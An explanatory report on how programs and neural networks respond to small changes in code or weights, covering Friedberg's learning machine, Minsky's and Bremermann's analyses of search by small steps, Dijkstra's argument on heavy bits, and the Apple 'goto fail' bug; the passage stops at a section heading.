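# How programs and neural networks respond to small changes in their code or weights

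## What counts as a small change to a program, and to a network?

Programmers edit code, engineers retrain neural networks, and faulty memory chips corrupt the stored form of either. Programs and networks have a reputation for responding to such changes in opposite ways. One wrong instruction can stop a program from working at all, whereas a trained network usually gives nearly the same answers when all its weights shift a little.

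As early as 1961, Marvin Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* discussed a machine that tried to write programs by altering one instruction at a time and did far worse than random guessing. Later measurements have complicated the contrast between fragile programs and robust networks, because many random edits to working software have no visible effect, and one wrong bit can ruin a very large network. The subject matters for reliability because systems suffer faults and need updates, and for control because correcting one thing a system does requires changing the system. Whether the contrast holds depends a good deal on what counts as a small change.

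### Instructions and weights

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. The instructions are discrete, meaning that each comes from a fixed set of possibilities with nothing in between. For example, a comparison can be "greater than" or "less than", but not a mixture of the two. An *instruction-level change* is an edit to this list, such as deleting, copying, swapping or replacing an instruction.

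The amount of code changed by a single edit varies. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied and swapped statements in C programs, and did the same with instructions in assembly code, the low-level code that a compiler produces from those statements. One C statement corresponds to roughly three assembly instructions. Statements can also contain other statements, so one deletion sometimes removes a whole block of code. *Software Entropy* (2026) treats the variants of a program as points in a graph, with a line between any two that differ by a single edit. Distance in such a graph is a whole number of edits and does not measure how differently two neighbours behave.

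A neural network is a fixed computation, f(x; w), where x is the input and w is a long list of numbers, the *weights*. The computation consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (which also counts as a weight here), applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the units of the next layer. The US telecommunications agency NTIA's *Glossary* defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. A *parameter-level change* is a change in the value of one or more numbers that a fixed computation uses. Such a change can be as small as the precision of the stored numbers allows. A network still runs after its weights are changed, since any list of ordinary numbers of the right length is a possible w, whereas an edit to a program's text may stop it from compiling.

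People rarely choose weights by hand. They choose the network's structure, a set of examples, and a *loss*, which is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. *Training* uses a procedure called gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeats this many times. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) compares this to a machine with one knob per weight and an optimiser that turns them all. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples, so it is also a parameter-level change. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights frozen and train a small set of extra numbers added to the model.

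### The system and its input

In this report, *behaviour* means the outputs a system gives on a stated set of inputs. The set has to be stated because two systems can give the same outputs on every input in one set and different outputs outside it.

Changing a system's input differs from changing the system itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts a language model's weights as part of the model, because training sets them and they usually stay fixed after deployment, but it does not count the user's prompt. Similarly, the well-known image alterations that fool a classifier but are too faint for a person to see change the input and leave the network as it was. Biologists make a similar distinction, which Schulte and colleagues borrow: an organism has mutational robustness if it withstands changes to its genes, and environmental robustness if it withstands changes in its surroundings.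 The two often occur together in organisms, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### One threshold, written twice

A small example shows how much the effect depends on which change one picks. A program takes a whole number x from 0 to 100 and contains the instruction "stop when x is greater than 50", so it stops on 50 of the 101 inputs and continues on the other 51. A network with a single unit can make the same decision. It computes the score 1·x − 50, where 1 is the weight on the input and −50 is the constant, and stops when the score is above 0.

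| System | Change | Rule afterwards | Answers that change, of 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | "greater than" becomes "less than" | stop when x < 50 | 100 |
| Program | "greater than" becomes "greater than or equal" | stop when x ≥ 50 | 1 |
| Program | the instruction disappears | never stop | 50 |
| Program | 50 becomes 51 | stop when x > 51 | 1 |
| Program | 50 becomes 55 | stop when x > 55 | 5 |
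| Program | 50 becomes 75 | stop when x > 75 | 25 |
| One-unit network | weight falls by 1%, to 0.99 | stop when x > 50.5 (about) | 0 |
| One-unit network | weight rises by 1%, to 1.01 | stop when x > 49.5 (about) | 1 |
| One-unit network | weight rises by 10%, to 1.1 | stop when x > 45.5 (about) | 5 |
| One-unit network | weight doubles, to 2 | stop when x > 25 | 25 |
| One-unit network | weight changes sign, to −1 | never stop | 50 |

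("Less than" changes 100 answers and not 101 because the input 50 fails both comparisons.)

Larger increases in the weight make more answers wrong, first 1, then 5, then 25. Engineers call this *graceful degradation*, meaning that a system's performance declines gradually as damage grows, instead of collapsing at the first fault. But the program degrades just as gradually when its constant is changed, with the same three counts of wrong answers. Changes to the comparison sign have no such scale, because "greater than" can't be slightly reversed.

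Reversing the sign of the weight, as in the network's last row, has exactly the same effect as deleting the program's only instruction. The change in value is large, since the weight moves by 200% of its size. But it can be the smallest change possible to what the computer stores, because the usual format for such numbers keeps the sign in one binary digit. A *bit flip*, the change of one stored digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, can therefore reverse the sign.

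### Three ways to measure the effect

Researchers have measured the effects of changes in three main ways, and the results can differ for the same change.

One is the share of changes that do no harm. The experimenter makes many changes, one at a time, and counts those after which the system still passes every test it passed before. These are *neutral changes*, and for random edits to programs Schulte and colleagues call their share *mutational robustness*. The share depends on the tests. If the tests for the stopping rule use only the inputs 10 and 90, the rule still passes when its comparison is changed to "greater than or equal" or its constant is changed to 51. If someone adds the input 50, the only input on which the original and edited comparisons differ, "greater than or equal" fails. *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024)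 gives three conditions for a test to expose an edit: the run must reach the edited instruction, the edit must put the program into a wrong state, and the wrong state must carry through to the output. On input 10, the run reaches the edited comparison, but both versions return "no", so the program never enters a wrong state.

A second measure is the size of the change in output. For yes-or-no answers, this is the fraction that differ, as in the table. For numerical outputs, it is the distance between the old number and the new one. The one-unit network produces both a score and a yes-or-no answer. When its weight falls by 1%, the score shifts by 0.01 times x, which is at most 1 on these inputs, but no answer changes because no score crosses zero. A change to a network that sorts pictures into categories can likewise shift the scores for every picture slightly without changing any picture's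 category. Such a change is neutral when measured by category but not when measured by score.

The remaining measure is the share of changes that improve the system, which requires a standard of what is better. Suppose the designer had meant the program to stop at 50 as well, so the original rule is wrong at that one input. Replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal" fixes the mistake, and so does lowering the constant to 49 or raising the network's weight by 1%. If the only tests were 10 and 90, all three repairs would leave the results unchanged and count as harmless. The "harmless" and "improving" categories therefore overlap, and adding their shares would count some changes twice.

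In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to a language model's weights and measured the fraction of noisy copies whose score on a task rose by at least a stated margin. They call this fraction *solution density*. The copies that gained most on one task tended to lose on others, so solution density is specific to a task. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) ran a similar random search for nine behaviours and, for three of them, found no improved copy in any model it tested.

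### Random changes and chosen ones

How someone chooses a change also matters. Suppose an edit to the program replaces "greater than" with one of the five other standard comparisons. "Greater than or equal" changes 1 answer, "not equal" 50, "equal" 51, "less than" 100, and "less than or equal" all 101. A random pick changes about 61 answers on average. An attacker would pick "less than or equal", and a programmer who wanted to include 50 would pick "greater than or equal". Each makes one edit in the same place, but the results range from a repair to total failure. A study of random changes therefore gives an average, which is a poor guide to what an attacker can find or what a competent engineer can achieve.

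Random changes to weights also differ from random edits to code in that they usually alter every weight at once. Gan and Isola changed each weight by a separate random number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005, so each weight typically moved by a few thousandths. Across half a billion weights, these movements add up to a straight-line distance of about 112, since the distance grows with the square root of the number of weights. It is hard to say whether this is a smaller change than deleting one instruction, because there is no common unit. A comparison between programs and networks therefore has to state what it holds equal.

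People usually change a network deliberately by training it, and have had no equivalent of editing code directly. Some recent work attempts such edits. In November 2026 a group at MIT introduced the term "weight-space programming" for having a language model read and rewrite a network's weights directly, without gradient descent. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the group gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of a controller that drove a simulated car into a ramp and stalled. The model changed about 6,000 of the controller's 171,664 weights (3.5%), and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. The group also reports raising a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights.

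These are early claims. Most of the group's experiments rest on one to four attempts, and its post does not describe controls. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested another language model's ability to read weights and found that several of the model's statements about the weights were wrong, though the paper is not presented as a refutation of the MIT results. If the MIT results hold up, they show only that a few well-chosen weight changes can greatly alter a network's behavior. Random changes of the same size could still have very little effect.

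### Programs have parameters, and networks have code

The stopping rule and the one-unit network compute the same function, and the 50 in the program plays the same role as the −50 in the network. Changing either number is a parameter-level change, and either change can be mild. Real programs contain many such numbers. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Minsky describes, was written by hand but included a small set of trainable weights. It scored a position by a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre, and it adjusted the weights itself. *MLIRBench* (2026), a test of how well language models reason about compiler code, separates changes to a program's parameters from changes to its operators, structure and surface syntax, and it records whether the result is equivalent, divergent or an error.

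Networks also have code. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *DeepMutation* that a network's behaviour comes mostly from its structure and weights, and that developers define the structure in an ordinary programming language. Their method for testing networks includes removing a layer or the functions that a layer's units apply to their sums, both of which are instruction-level changes. They could not directly apply standard tools for editing programs at random, because even a slight edit to the training code can make it crash or train the network badly.

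The main contrast is between changing an instruction and changing a number, and only secondarily between programs and networks. Instructions determine most of what a typical program does, with some constants among them, while a large network has a fairly short piece of code and billions of weights. A random change will therefore usually hit an instruction in a program and a number in a network.

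## What happened when early researchers tried to improve programs by small changes?

In the summer of 1957 R. M. Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, used an IBM 704 computer at the company's research centre in Poughkeepsie to find out whether a machine could improve a program by itself. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to…* (1958) quotes him explaining that people can tell a machine exactly how to translate a language or direct an organisation only if they first reduce the activity to an exact science. He thought the alternative was a machine that could do such things without exact instructions.

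One early researcher made small changes to a program and kept those that seemed to work. The method failed so badly that other researchers soon cited it as a warning. Much of what people still say about how programs respond to small changes comes from their attempts to explain the failure.

### Friedberg's learning machine

An ordinary computer keeps its program in memory, with one instruction in each numbered location, so a second program can rewrite the first. In *A Learning Machine* (1958), Friedberg proposed a procedure that runs many programs and records which succeed. It then chooses, for each location, the instruction that appeared there most often in successful programs.

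Friedberg tested this on an imaginary computer called Herman, much simpler than the 704, which he simulated on the 704 along with a "teacher" and a "learner". Minsky describes the procedure, which went roughly like this:

1. Friedberg set a simple task, such as computing the AND of two stored bits and putting the result in an assigned location. (The AND is 1 if both bits are 1, and otherwise 0.)
2. A generator produced a random program of 64 instructions.
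3. Herman ran the program, which either succeeded or failed. There were no marks in between.
4. A success raised the chance that each instruction in the program would appear again in the same location.
5. The learner changed one instruction, and Herman ran the new program.

The procedure treats the 64 locations more or less independently. If a program succeeds, the procedure credits the instruction in location 12, for example, whether or not that instruction contributed to the success.

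The machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but according to Minsky it took about 1,000 times longer than drawing a completely new program at random after each failure. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reports several hundred thousand errors before the first success on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. If both figures refer to the same task, random drawing would have needed only a few hundred programs to find one that worked, so working programs were not very rare.

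A learner that changes one instruction at a time can do worse than chance, because programs that differ by a single instruction tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose one instruction puts Herman in an endless loop. The program then fails whatever the other 63 instructions are. If the learner changes one location at random, it leaves the loop in place 63 times out of 64, and it needs 64 attempts on average to hit the faulty instruction. Drawing a completely new program replaces all 64 instructions at once. A long series of programs that each differ by one instruction therefore gives much less information than the same number of independent draws.

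### Larger steps and smaller problems

In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the machine's performance by modifying the program generator and the scoring rules. They also tried "priming", which meant starting the machine with some useful instructions already in place. Minsky reports that these changes improved the system, but it still performed a little worse than chance.

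The researchers also ran machines without the scoring mechanism, and the machines with it generally did better. They took this as a sign that grading individual instructions could be the basis of a learning machine.

Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement had only made the search more random by making it take larger steps. A search that becomes more random will perform closer to chance, so a rise from far below chance to slightly below it is not evidence of learning. He wanted to see at least some results better than chance before anyone claimed the mechanism worked.

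The two sides used different standards. One compared machines with and without scoring, which shows whether scoring helps a particular design. Minsky compared the machines with chance, which shows whether the design is worth using, so his standard is clearly the right one for anyone who wants a practical method. But his explanation is incomplete, because if extra randomness had produced all of the improvement, machines with scoring should have done no better than machines without it, unless scoring also made the steps larger. Scoring may have given a real benefit that was too small to matter.

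In the second paper, Friedberg and colleagues also had a success that neither side disputed. They treated automatic debugging as a kind of search and found that it helped to divide a problem into parts and deal with them in order of difficulty. Minsky points out that this demonstration used no reinforcement mechanism.

Dividing a problem into parts that can be tested separately greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. Suppose a simple task takes 300,000 attempts on average, and a larger task consists of two such parts. If the only test is whether the whole program works, both parts have to be right at the same time, which takes about 300,000 × 300,000 attempts, or 90 billion. *Some experiments in machine learning* makes this calculation for Friedberg's method and arrives at perhaps a million hours of computer time. If each part has its own test, the search can finish one and then start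 on the other, which takes about 600,000 attempts in total. The saving comes from the first test showing when half of the work is done, since the individual changes are no better than before.

### Minsky on flat ground

Minsky attributed the failure both to the space the machine was searching and to how it assigned credit.

*Hill-climbing* is an obvious way to improve a machine that has adjustable settings x₁, …, xₙ and a score E that depends on them, when no formula for E is known. Someone varies each setting slightly, finds the direction in which E rises fastest, moves a short way in that direction, and repeats until nothing improves. The method is attractive mainly because the number of trials needed to find the direction is roughly proportional to the number of settings. Going from 64 settings to 128 therefore only doubles the work, whereas an exhaustive search would take 2⁶⁴ times as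 long if each setting had two values.

The method works only if nearby points have related scores. Minsky stresses that knowing which of two trials is better is not enough, because the searcher also has to know where to look next. He calls whatever ties promising points together a "heuristic connection". Ordinary distance provides this connection for a smooth function of numerical settings, but it isn't obvious that the number of changed instructions does so for programs.

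Minsky thought that on really hard problems, hill-climbing might never find a significant peak at all. He considered this more fundamental than the difficulty people usually mention, that the search may stop on a minor peak. In such problems, a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a large one, so the space consists mostly of flat regions. He and Oliver Selfridge had named this the *mesa phenomenon*, after the flat-topped hills of the American southwest. A search that takes small steps on flat ground wanders without gaining information, and steps large enough to be useful would be too large for the method to count as hill-climbing.

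Suppose a program for Friedberg's task computes the AND of the two bits correctly but stores the result in the wrong location. A programmer would say it is one instruction away from working, but it scores no better than a program that does nothing, because the assigned location still holds whatever was there before. Giving partial marks would not necessarily help, since a program that always answers 0 is right for three of the four possible pairs of bits without reading the bits.

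Writers later used the word "brittle" for a related but different idea. *Computational Brittleness and the Evolution of Computer Viruses* (1996) uses "computationally brittle" for programs that a random change will almost certainly stop from functioning. This describes programs that already work, whereas the mesa phenomenon is mainly a problem for a search that starts among programs that don't, where most changes replace one failure with another. Minsky's account also allows for changes that make no difference, and a working program that could undergo many such changes would not be brittle in the 1996 sense. Friedberg's experiments tell us a good deal about how hard it is to find a working program by small changes, but they did not measure how often a random change breaks one.

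### Which instruction deserves the credit?

The second part of Minsky's explanation is *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which parts of a system deserve credit or blame for a result. A game of chess involves many decisions but ends in a single win, loss or draw. In the same way, a program's success depends on many instructions, but the learner receives only the overall result.

Friedberg's scheme gave credit to instructions one at a time. To see what can go wrong, take a program in which one instruction saves a number in place X or place Y, and a later instruction fetches it from X or Y. The program works if the two places match. If the learner tries all four combinations equally often, each of the four possible instructions is in a successful program half the time:

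| Save in | Fetch from | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | X | works |
| X | Y | fails |
| Y | X | fails |
| Y | Y | works |

The four instructions get identical scores, although the matching pairs always succeed and the others always fail. This matters little with only two locations, because a lucky run would favour X in one location and the other would soon follow. With 64 locations, most of which affect what the others should contain, luck is much less likely to produce a consistent set of instructions. Minsky concluded that credit for a working program can be assigned only to functional groups of instructions, such as subroutines (blocks of code that do one job for the rest of a program). Since these groups form hierarchies, he did not expect reinforcing single instructions to work well.

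Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had built early programs for proving theorems, wrote an eight-page comment on Friedberg's *A Learning Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1958). The comment is dated 17 March, about two months after the paper appeared. Minsky quotes Newell's general view that the result of a whole game, "win, lose or draw", probably contains too little information for a machine to learn anything in a reasonable time.

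Information theory allows a rough check. A trial with two equally likely outcomes gives one bit of information. But if only one program in 100,000 succeeds, nearly every trial fails, and each gives about 0.0002 bits on average. The learner would need more than 5,000 trials to gain one bit, and it has 64 instructions to choose.

Newell proposed dividing the problem into goals and subgoals and reinforcing whatever achieved each of them, so that one game would give many results. Minsky agreed, and his review describes Samuel's checkers program, which already did something similar. The program scored positions with a weighted sum of features, and it didn't have to wait for the end of a game to adjust the weights. At each move it compared the score the weights gave a position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead. The sign of the difference showed whether the first score was too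 high or too low, and the program adjusted its weights accordingly. Minsky called it the outstanding example of a game-playing program that matched average human ability.

Unlike Friedberg's program, Samuel's changed numbers instead of instructions and got feedback at every move. The comparison can't show how much each difference contributed to its success. It does show that learning by small changes could work in 1961, provided the program changed the right things and got feedback often enough.

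### A doubt about networks

Minsky thought credit assignment was also a problem for neural networks, and wrote that researchers on "random neural nets" did not seem to feel how urgent it was. If a task involves a million decisions, a learner could give each a millionth of the credit. This works when the decisions are largely independent, but a system built that way can solve only fairly easy problems.

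The size of the increments becomes an obstacle on harder problems. Minsky gives a simple reinforcement rule in which a reward changes the probability p of a certain response to qp + (1 − q), where q is between 0 and 1. If q is 0.9, one reward raises p from 0.5 to 0.55, and a few lucky results can push p far in the wrong direction. If q is 0.999, one reward raises p only to 0.5005, so luck averages out but learning is very slow. Minsky expected that "the running times would become fantastic" if decisions were arranged in hierarchies and the increments were small enough to make convergence likely.

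A rough estimate supports him, given what he assumed about the feedback. The error in an estimated success rate shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. If one decision changes the success rate by one part in a million, it takes about a trillion trials (a million squared) to distinguish its effect from luck.

He was also not convinced that "incremental" or "statistical" learning should have a central role in models of intelligence, since an intelligent machine should often be able to learn something definite from a single experience. His doubts have proved wrong for large networks, which engineers now train by gradient descent, adjusting billions of weights in very many small steps. But he came close to the answer when he wrote that complex problems would need success defined "in some rich local sense", since gradient descent gives every weight its own signal.

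### Bremermann's points of stagnation

Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, came to the subject from biology. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, treated evolution as a search for the highest value of a fitness function f(x₁, …, xₙ), where each variable stands for a gene and is either 0 or 1. If evolution changes one gene at a time and keeps only improvements, it soon reaches a state that no single change improves. Bremermann called this a *point of stagnation*. It need not be anywhere near the best state, as he showed with just two variables:

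| x₁ | x₂ | f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (0, 0) the fitness is 1/2. Changing either variable alone lowers it to 0, so the search stays where it is. Changing both together raises it to 1. The two instructions that save and fetch a number would behave the same way if Y were a better place than X to store it. Moving both instructions to Y would improve the program, but moving only one would break it.

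Escaping from a point of stagnation may require changing any number of variables at once, from 2 up to n. The number of ways to choose k variables out of n is n!/(k!(n − k)!), which grows very quickly. For 64 variables, the number of instructions in Friedberg's programs, it comes to:

| Variables changed at once | Combinations to try |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 41,664 |
| 4 | 635,376 |
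| 32 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The number of combinations is largest when k is half of n. Bremermann used Stirling's approximation for factorials to show that its base-2 logarithm is then about n, so there are nearly 2ⁿ combinations of this size alone. Trying them all is almost as hopeless as trying every possible state. The search is even harder with real instructions, because each location can hold many alternatives instead of two.

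The number of changes could also be left to chance, with each variable changing independently with probability p in every trial. Bremermann says that improvement is in many cases fastest when p = 1/n for n variables, which means an average of one change per trial. With 1,000 variables, about a quarter of the trials would then change two or more of them, but rarely the right ones. A particular pair would change together with probability p², or one in a million, and a particular set of three with probability p³, or one in a billion. A search using the rate that is best for ordinary progress would therefore be extremely slow to get past a point of stagnation.

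Bremermann also didn't expect faster computers to solve the problem. In the first half of his paper, he uses Einstein's relation between mass and energy and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to argue that no machine can process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass, though he presents this as a conjecture. If it's right, a computer as heavy as the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process at most about 10⁹³ bits. Three hundred binary variables already have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, and the 10,000 genes he took as a low estimate for a human have about 10³⁰⁰⁰.

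The two-variable example proves that points of stagnation can exist, but it doesn't show how common they are in real programs or organisms. As evidence that they matter in practice, Bremermann cites Friedberg's result and the difficulties several colleagues had with complicated problems. He also saw that such cases were hard to interpret. For example, if the fitness function measures how well a game strategy performs, one can only sample it by playing games. For his own experiments, he chose problems that mathematicians understood completely and could already solve by better methods.

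### Continuous variables got stuck too

Bremermann and S. Salaff, who did the programming, first tried to solve systems of linear equations by evolution. Their program inserted trial values for the unknowns and calculated how far each equation was from being satisfied. It combined these errors into a fitness value that was 0 only at the exact solution. It then changed the trial values by small amounts and kept the changes that improved the fitness.

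The experiment is directly relevant to neural networks because the unknowns in linear equations are continuous, like a network's weights. There are no instructions to break, and a small enough change in an unknown always has a small effect on the errors. If small changes failed to improve programs only because instructions are discrete, the method should have worked here.

For well-conditioned systems of no more than about ten unknowns, the search came close to the solution within a few minutes of machine time, given some prior knowledge of the range of the answers. Bremermann calls a system *well conditioned* if the ratio between its largest and smallest eigenvalues is close to one. Eigenvalues measure how strongly the system responds to changes in different directions. On badly conditioned systems, the search got stuck. Smaller steps allowed some further progress before it got stuck again.

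A made-up pair of equations shows how this happens:

x − 0.98y = 0.02
−0.98x + y = 0.02

The solution is x = 1, y = 1, and the eigenvalues are 1.98 and 0.02, a ratio of 99. The total error is the sum of the two equations' squared errors, and the starting point is (0, 0).

| Trial values (x, y) | Total error |
| --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.0008 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.0203 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.0203 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.00065 |
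| (1, 1) | 0 |

Raising either unknown alone by 0.1 makes the error about 25 times larger, while raising both together reduces it. Bremermann's example with two binary variables has the same problem. The low errors lie in a narrow diagonal valley, and the search can move only parallel to the axes, so nearly every step takes it up one of the sides. Steps in one unknown help only if they are smaller than about 0.0004. This limit shrinks as the search nears the solution, to about 0.00004 at (0.9, 0.9), so a search with any fixed step size eventually stops short.

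So a search by small steps can fail even in a perfectly smooth space if each step can change only one variable. This differs from the problem with Minsky's mesas, where the ground is flat and there is no slope to follow. Here the ground slopes everywhere except at the solution, but the searcher can't move in the direction of the slope. Gradient descent avoids this restriction because it changes all the variables together, although bad conditioning slows it down too.

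Bremermann conjectured that sexual reproduction exists to rescue evolution from stagnation, and he and Salaff tried an artificial version of it. They ran the one-variable search from several starting points until each run got stuck. Then they "mated" the results, by averaging them or by combining their values at random, and ran the search again. None of the schemes they tried gave spectacular results on linear equations.

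They then turned to linear programming, which means minimising a linear function while satisfying a set of linear inequalities. These searches also got stuck, usually when they reached the boundary of the permitted region. Suppose that x and y can't be negative, that x + y can't exceed 1, and that the function to minimise is 10 − x − 2y. At x = 0.5, y = 0.5, its value is 8.5. Raising either variable alone would break the limit, and lowering either alone would increase the value. To reduce it, the search has to change both variables at once, for example by lowering x and raising y by the same amount.

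Mating worked better on these problems. The permitted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. Averaging two solutions stuck on different parts of the boundary therefore gave a point in the interior, from which the search could start again. With four variables or fewer, the method came close to the solution in a few seconds. With eight, the whole population tended to drift onto the same boundary plane, and the search got stuck again because averaging points on a plane only gives another point on that plane.

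## Why can one changed instruction alter everything a program does?

In Bremermann's equations, a small change in an unknown always had a small effect on the errors, even where the search got stuck. Edsger Dijkstra, in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, a talk he wrote in 1988, denied that programs have even this much regularity. Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, claimed that computing has no "meaningful metric" in which small changes and small effects go together, and that it never will. (A metric is a rule for measuring how far apart two things are.)

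He contrasted programs with the analogue devices people grow up with. A violinist who misplaces a finger slightly plays slightly out of tune, and someone who presses a pencil a little harder draws a slightly thicker line. People can also safely guess how such devices behave between two tests. If a hammer works on the smallest nail and the largest, they can assume it works on the sizes in between. This guess isn't safe with programs, since the stopping rule described earlier can be right at 10 and at 90 and still be wrong at 50.

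### Why some bits must be heavy

After someone challenged the claim in private, Dijkstra (1992), in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*, answered with a short proof:

1. A store holds n bits, and the smallest possible change to it is flipping one of them.
2. Each pattern of bits stands for a value, and d(x, y) is the distance between the values x and y. A detour is never shorter than the direct route, so d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y).
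3. Suppose small changes do have small effects, so that one flip moves the value by a distance of at most 1.
4. At most n flips turn any pattern into any other.
5. No two values can therefore be more than n apart.

If the values are whole numbers starting at 0, a 32-bit store can then hold only the numbers from 0 to 32. In ordinary binary notation, the same bits can hold any number from 0 to 4,294,967,295.

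A code can satisfy step 3 if the value is the number of bits that are 1, so that one flip always changes the value by exactly 1. But this code is extremely wasteful, since 601,080,390 different 32-bit patterns all stand for the number 16. Counting up to 4,294,967,295 would require that many bits, or about 537 million bytes, to store a single number. This is why Dijkstra wrote "never". He meant that small changes will have large effects for as long as people refuse to use an exponential amount of storage when a linear amount will do.

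The proof also gives a minimum for the largest change that flipping one bit can cause. Getting from 0 to 4,294,967,295 takes at most 32 flips, so one of them must change the value by at least a 32nd of that range, or about 134 million. Most bits can still have much smaller effects. In ordinary binary, the bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2,147,483,648, and only five of the 32 are worth 134 million or more. Half are worth 32,768 or less, so a random flip has an even chance of changing the value by less than a thousandth of 1% of the range.

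A more serious objection is that the proof works only if "meaningful" requires distance to reflect something users care about, such as the size of a number. Dijkstra's stated requirements are only that distance is symmetrical, that it is zero from a value to itself, and that detours are never shorter. The number of bits in which two values differ meets all of these requirements. Under this definition, flipping any bit moves a value by a distance of exactly 1, and all 2ⁿ values fit within a distance of n without extra storage. But 0 and 2,147,483,648 also become neighbours, although a change from one to the other would matter a great deal in a bank balance.

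Dijkstra remarks that redundancy and error correction make no essential difference. Suppose a machine stores each of the 32 bits three times and reads whichever value is in the majority. One flip in an intact store now has no effect. But the proof also applies to this store of 96 bits, so some single flip must still move the value by at least a 96th of the range, about 45 million. This can happen only in a group of three that already contains an error, where another flip can change the majority. Dijkstra's remark is correct, but it understates the value of error correction, because a machine that repairs each error before the next one occurs never experiences such a flip.

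### From stored numbers to programs

A store can hold a program as well as a number, but the proof gives a much weaker result for programs. The natural distance between two programs is the share of inputs on which they give different results, and this can't exceed 100%, however long the programs are. If one 1,000-bit program always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", at most 1,000 flips turn one into the other, so at least one flip must change 0.1% or more of the results. That guarantees only a small change. The proof shows that numbers in compact notation must have heavy bits, but it doesn't show that a single edit can ruin a program. A single edit can do that because of how instructions work together.

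Dijkstra's colleagues questioned the claim on other grounds. *Teaching Computing Science* (Denning, 1989) contains his talk and replies from seven of them. David Parnas, a software engineer, pointed out that older technologies can be just as sensitive. When a structure vibrates near its resonant frequency, a slight change in the frequency can make it collapse. Richard Hamming, known for his work on error-correcting codes, wrote that ordinary language is equally vulnerable to a single error. For example, a missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a contract. Sensitivity is clearly not unique to computers, although Parnas's example isn't quite parallel. An engineer can keep reducing a change in frequency until its effect is small, but a change to a program can't be smaller than one bit.

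William Scherlis accepted the claim in principle but denied that software is discontinuous at every level. He argued that designers of large systems, such as the operating system UNIX and the text editor GNU Emacs, aim for "coarse continuity", in which a small investment produces a small improvement. He admitted that a small visible improvement may require engineers to redesign a whole component. His point therefore applies to edits that competent people choose carefully, and is no reason to expect the same of random edits.

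### How one instruction affects the others

The following program adds up ten prices. If the prices are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, it prints 55.

```
1  set total to 0
2  set i to 1
3  add price number i to total
4  add 1 to i
5  if i is 10 or less, go to 3
6  print total
```

| Edit | Result |
| --- | --- |
| In line 5, "10 or less" becomes "9 or less" | prints 45 |
| In line 3, "add" becomes "subtract" (from the total) | prints −55 |
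| In line 5, "10 or less" becomes "10 or more" | prints 1 |
| In line 5, "go to 3" becomes "go to 4" | prints 1 |
| In line 5, "go to 3" becomes "go to 2" | never stops |
| Line 4 disappears | never stops |
| Lines 3 and 4 change places | prints 54 plus whatever follows the tenth price in memory |
| Line 1 disappears | prints 1 plus whatever total held before |
| A new line that does nothing goes in between lines 1 and 2 | never stops |

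Line 5 is a *branch*, an instruction that determines which instruction runs next. Reversing its comparison doesn't change the addition in line 3, but the program now performs it once instead of ten times. A wrong instruction inside a loop also does more damage, because it runs on every pass.

The new line in the bottom row of the table has no effect of its own, but it pushes every later instruction down one place. The branch still goes to place 3, which now holds "set i to 1", so the count starts again on every pass. Deleting line 1 moves the later instructions up one place instead, so the branch goes to "add 1 to i" and the program adds only the first price. Programmers usually avoid such misdirected jumps by giving the target a name and letting the compiler work out its number. A wrong name can also break a program. If line 4 read "add 1 to j", i would stay at 1 and the loop would never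 end. Some languages would reject that line before the program ran because nobody had declared j, whereas others would create j without warning.

Instructions also affect each other through *shared state*, meaning stored values that several instructions read or change. Line 6 prints the value in `total`, whether or not it is right. In a large program, hundreds of instructions may use the same stored value, so if that value is wrong, correct instructions in distant parts of the code can produce wrong results.

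A famous mistake in Apple's software combined a branch with shared state. In February 2014 Apple released an urgent fix for code that its phones and computers used to check the identity of secure websites. The code carried out a series of checks and recorded the result of each in a variable called err, where 0 meant "no error". After each check, it was supposed to jump to a closing section named "fail" if err was anything other than 0. One of the jumps appeared twice in a row. In simplified form, the end of the code looked like this:

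```
if ((err = update(hash)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if ((err = finish(hash)) != 0)
    goto fail;
err = verify(signature);
fail:
    return err;
```

In the language C, an "if" controls only the next statement, however the programmer indents the lines below it. The second "goto fail" therefore always ran, and the program skipped verifying the website's signature. Since the earlier checks had succeeded, err was still 0, and the code reported success. An attacker who could intercept someone's connection could use this to impersonate a secure website.

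Genuine websites worked as before, because they would have passed the verification anyway. But the duplicated line made the code accept every forged signature it was meant to catch.

### "It just jams"

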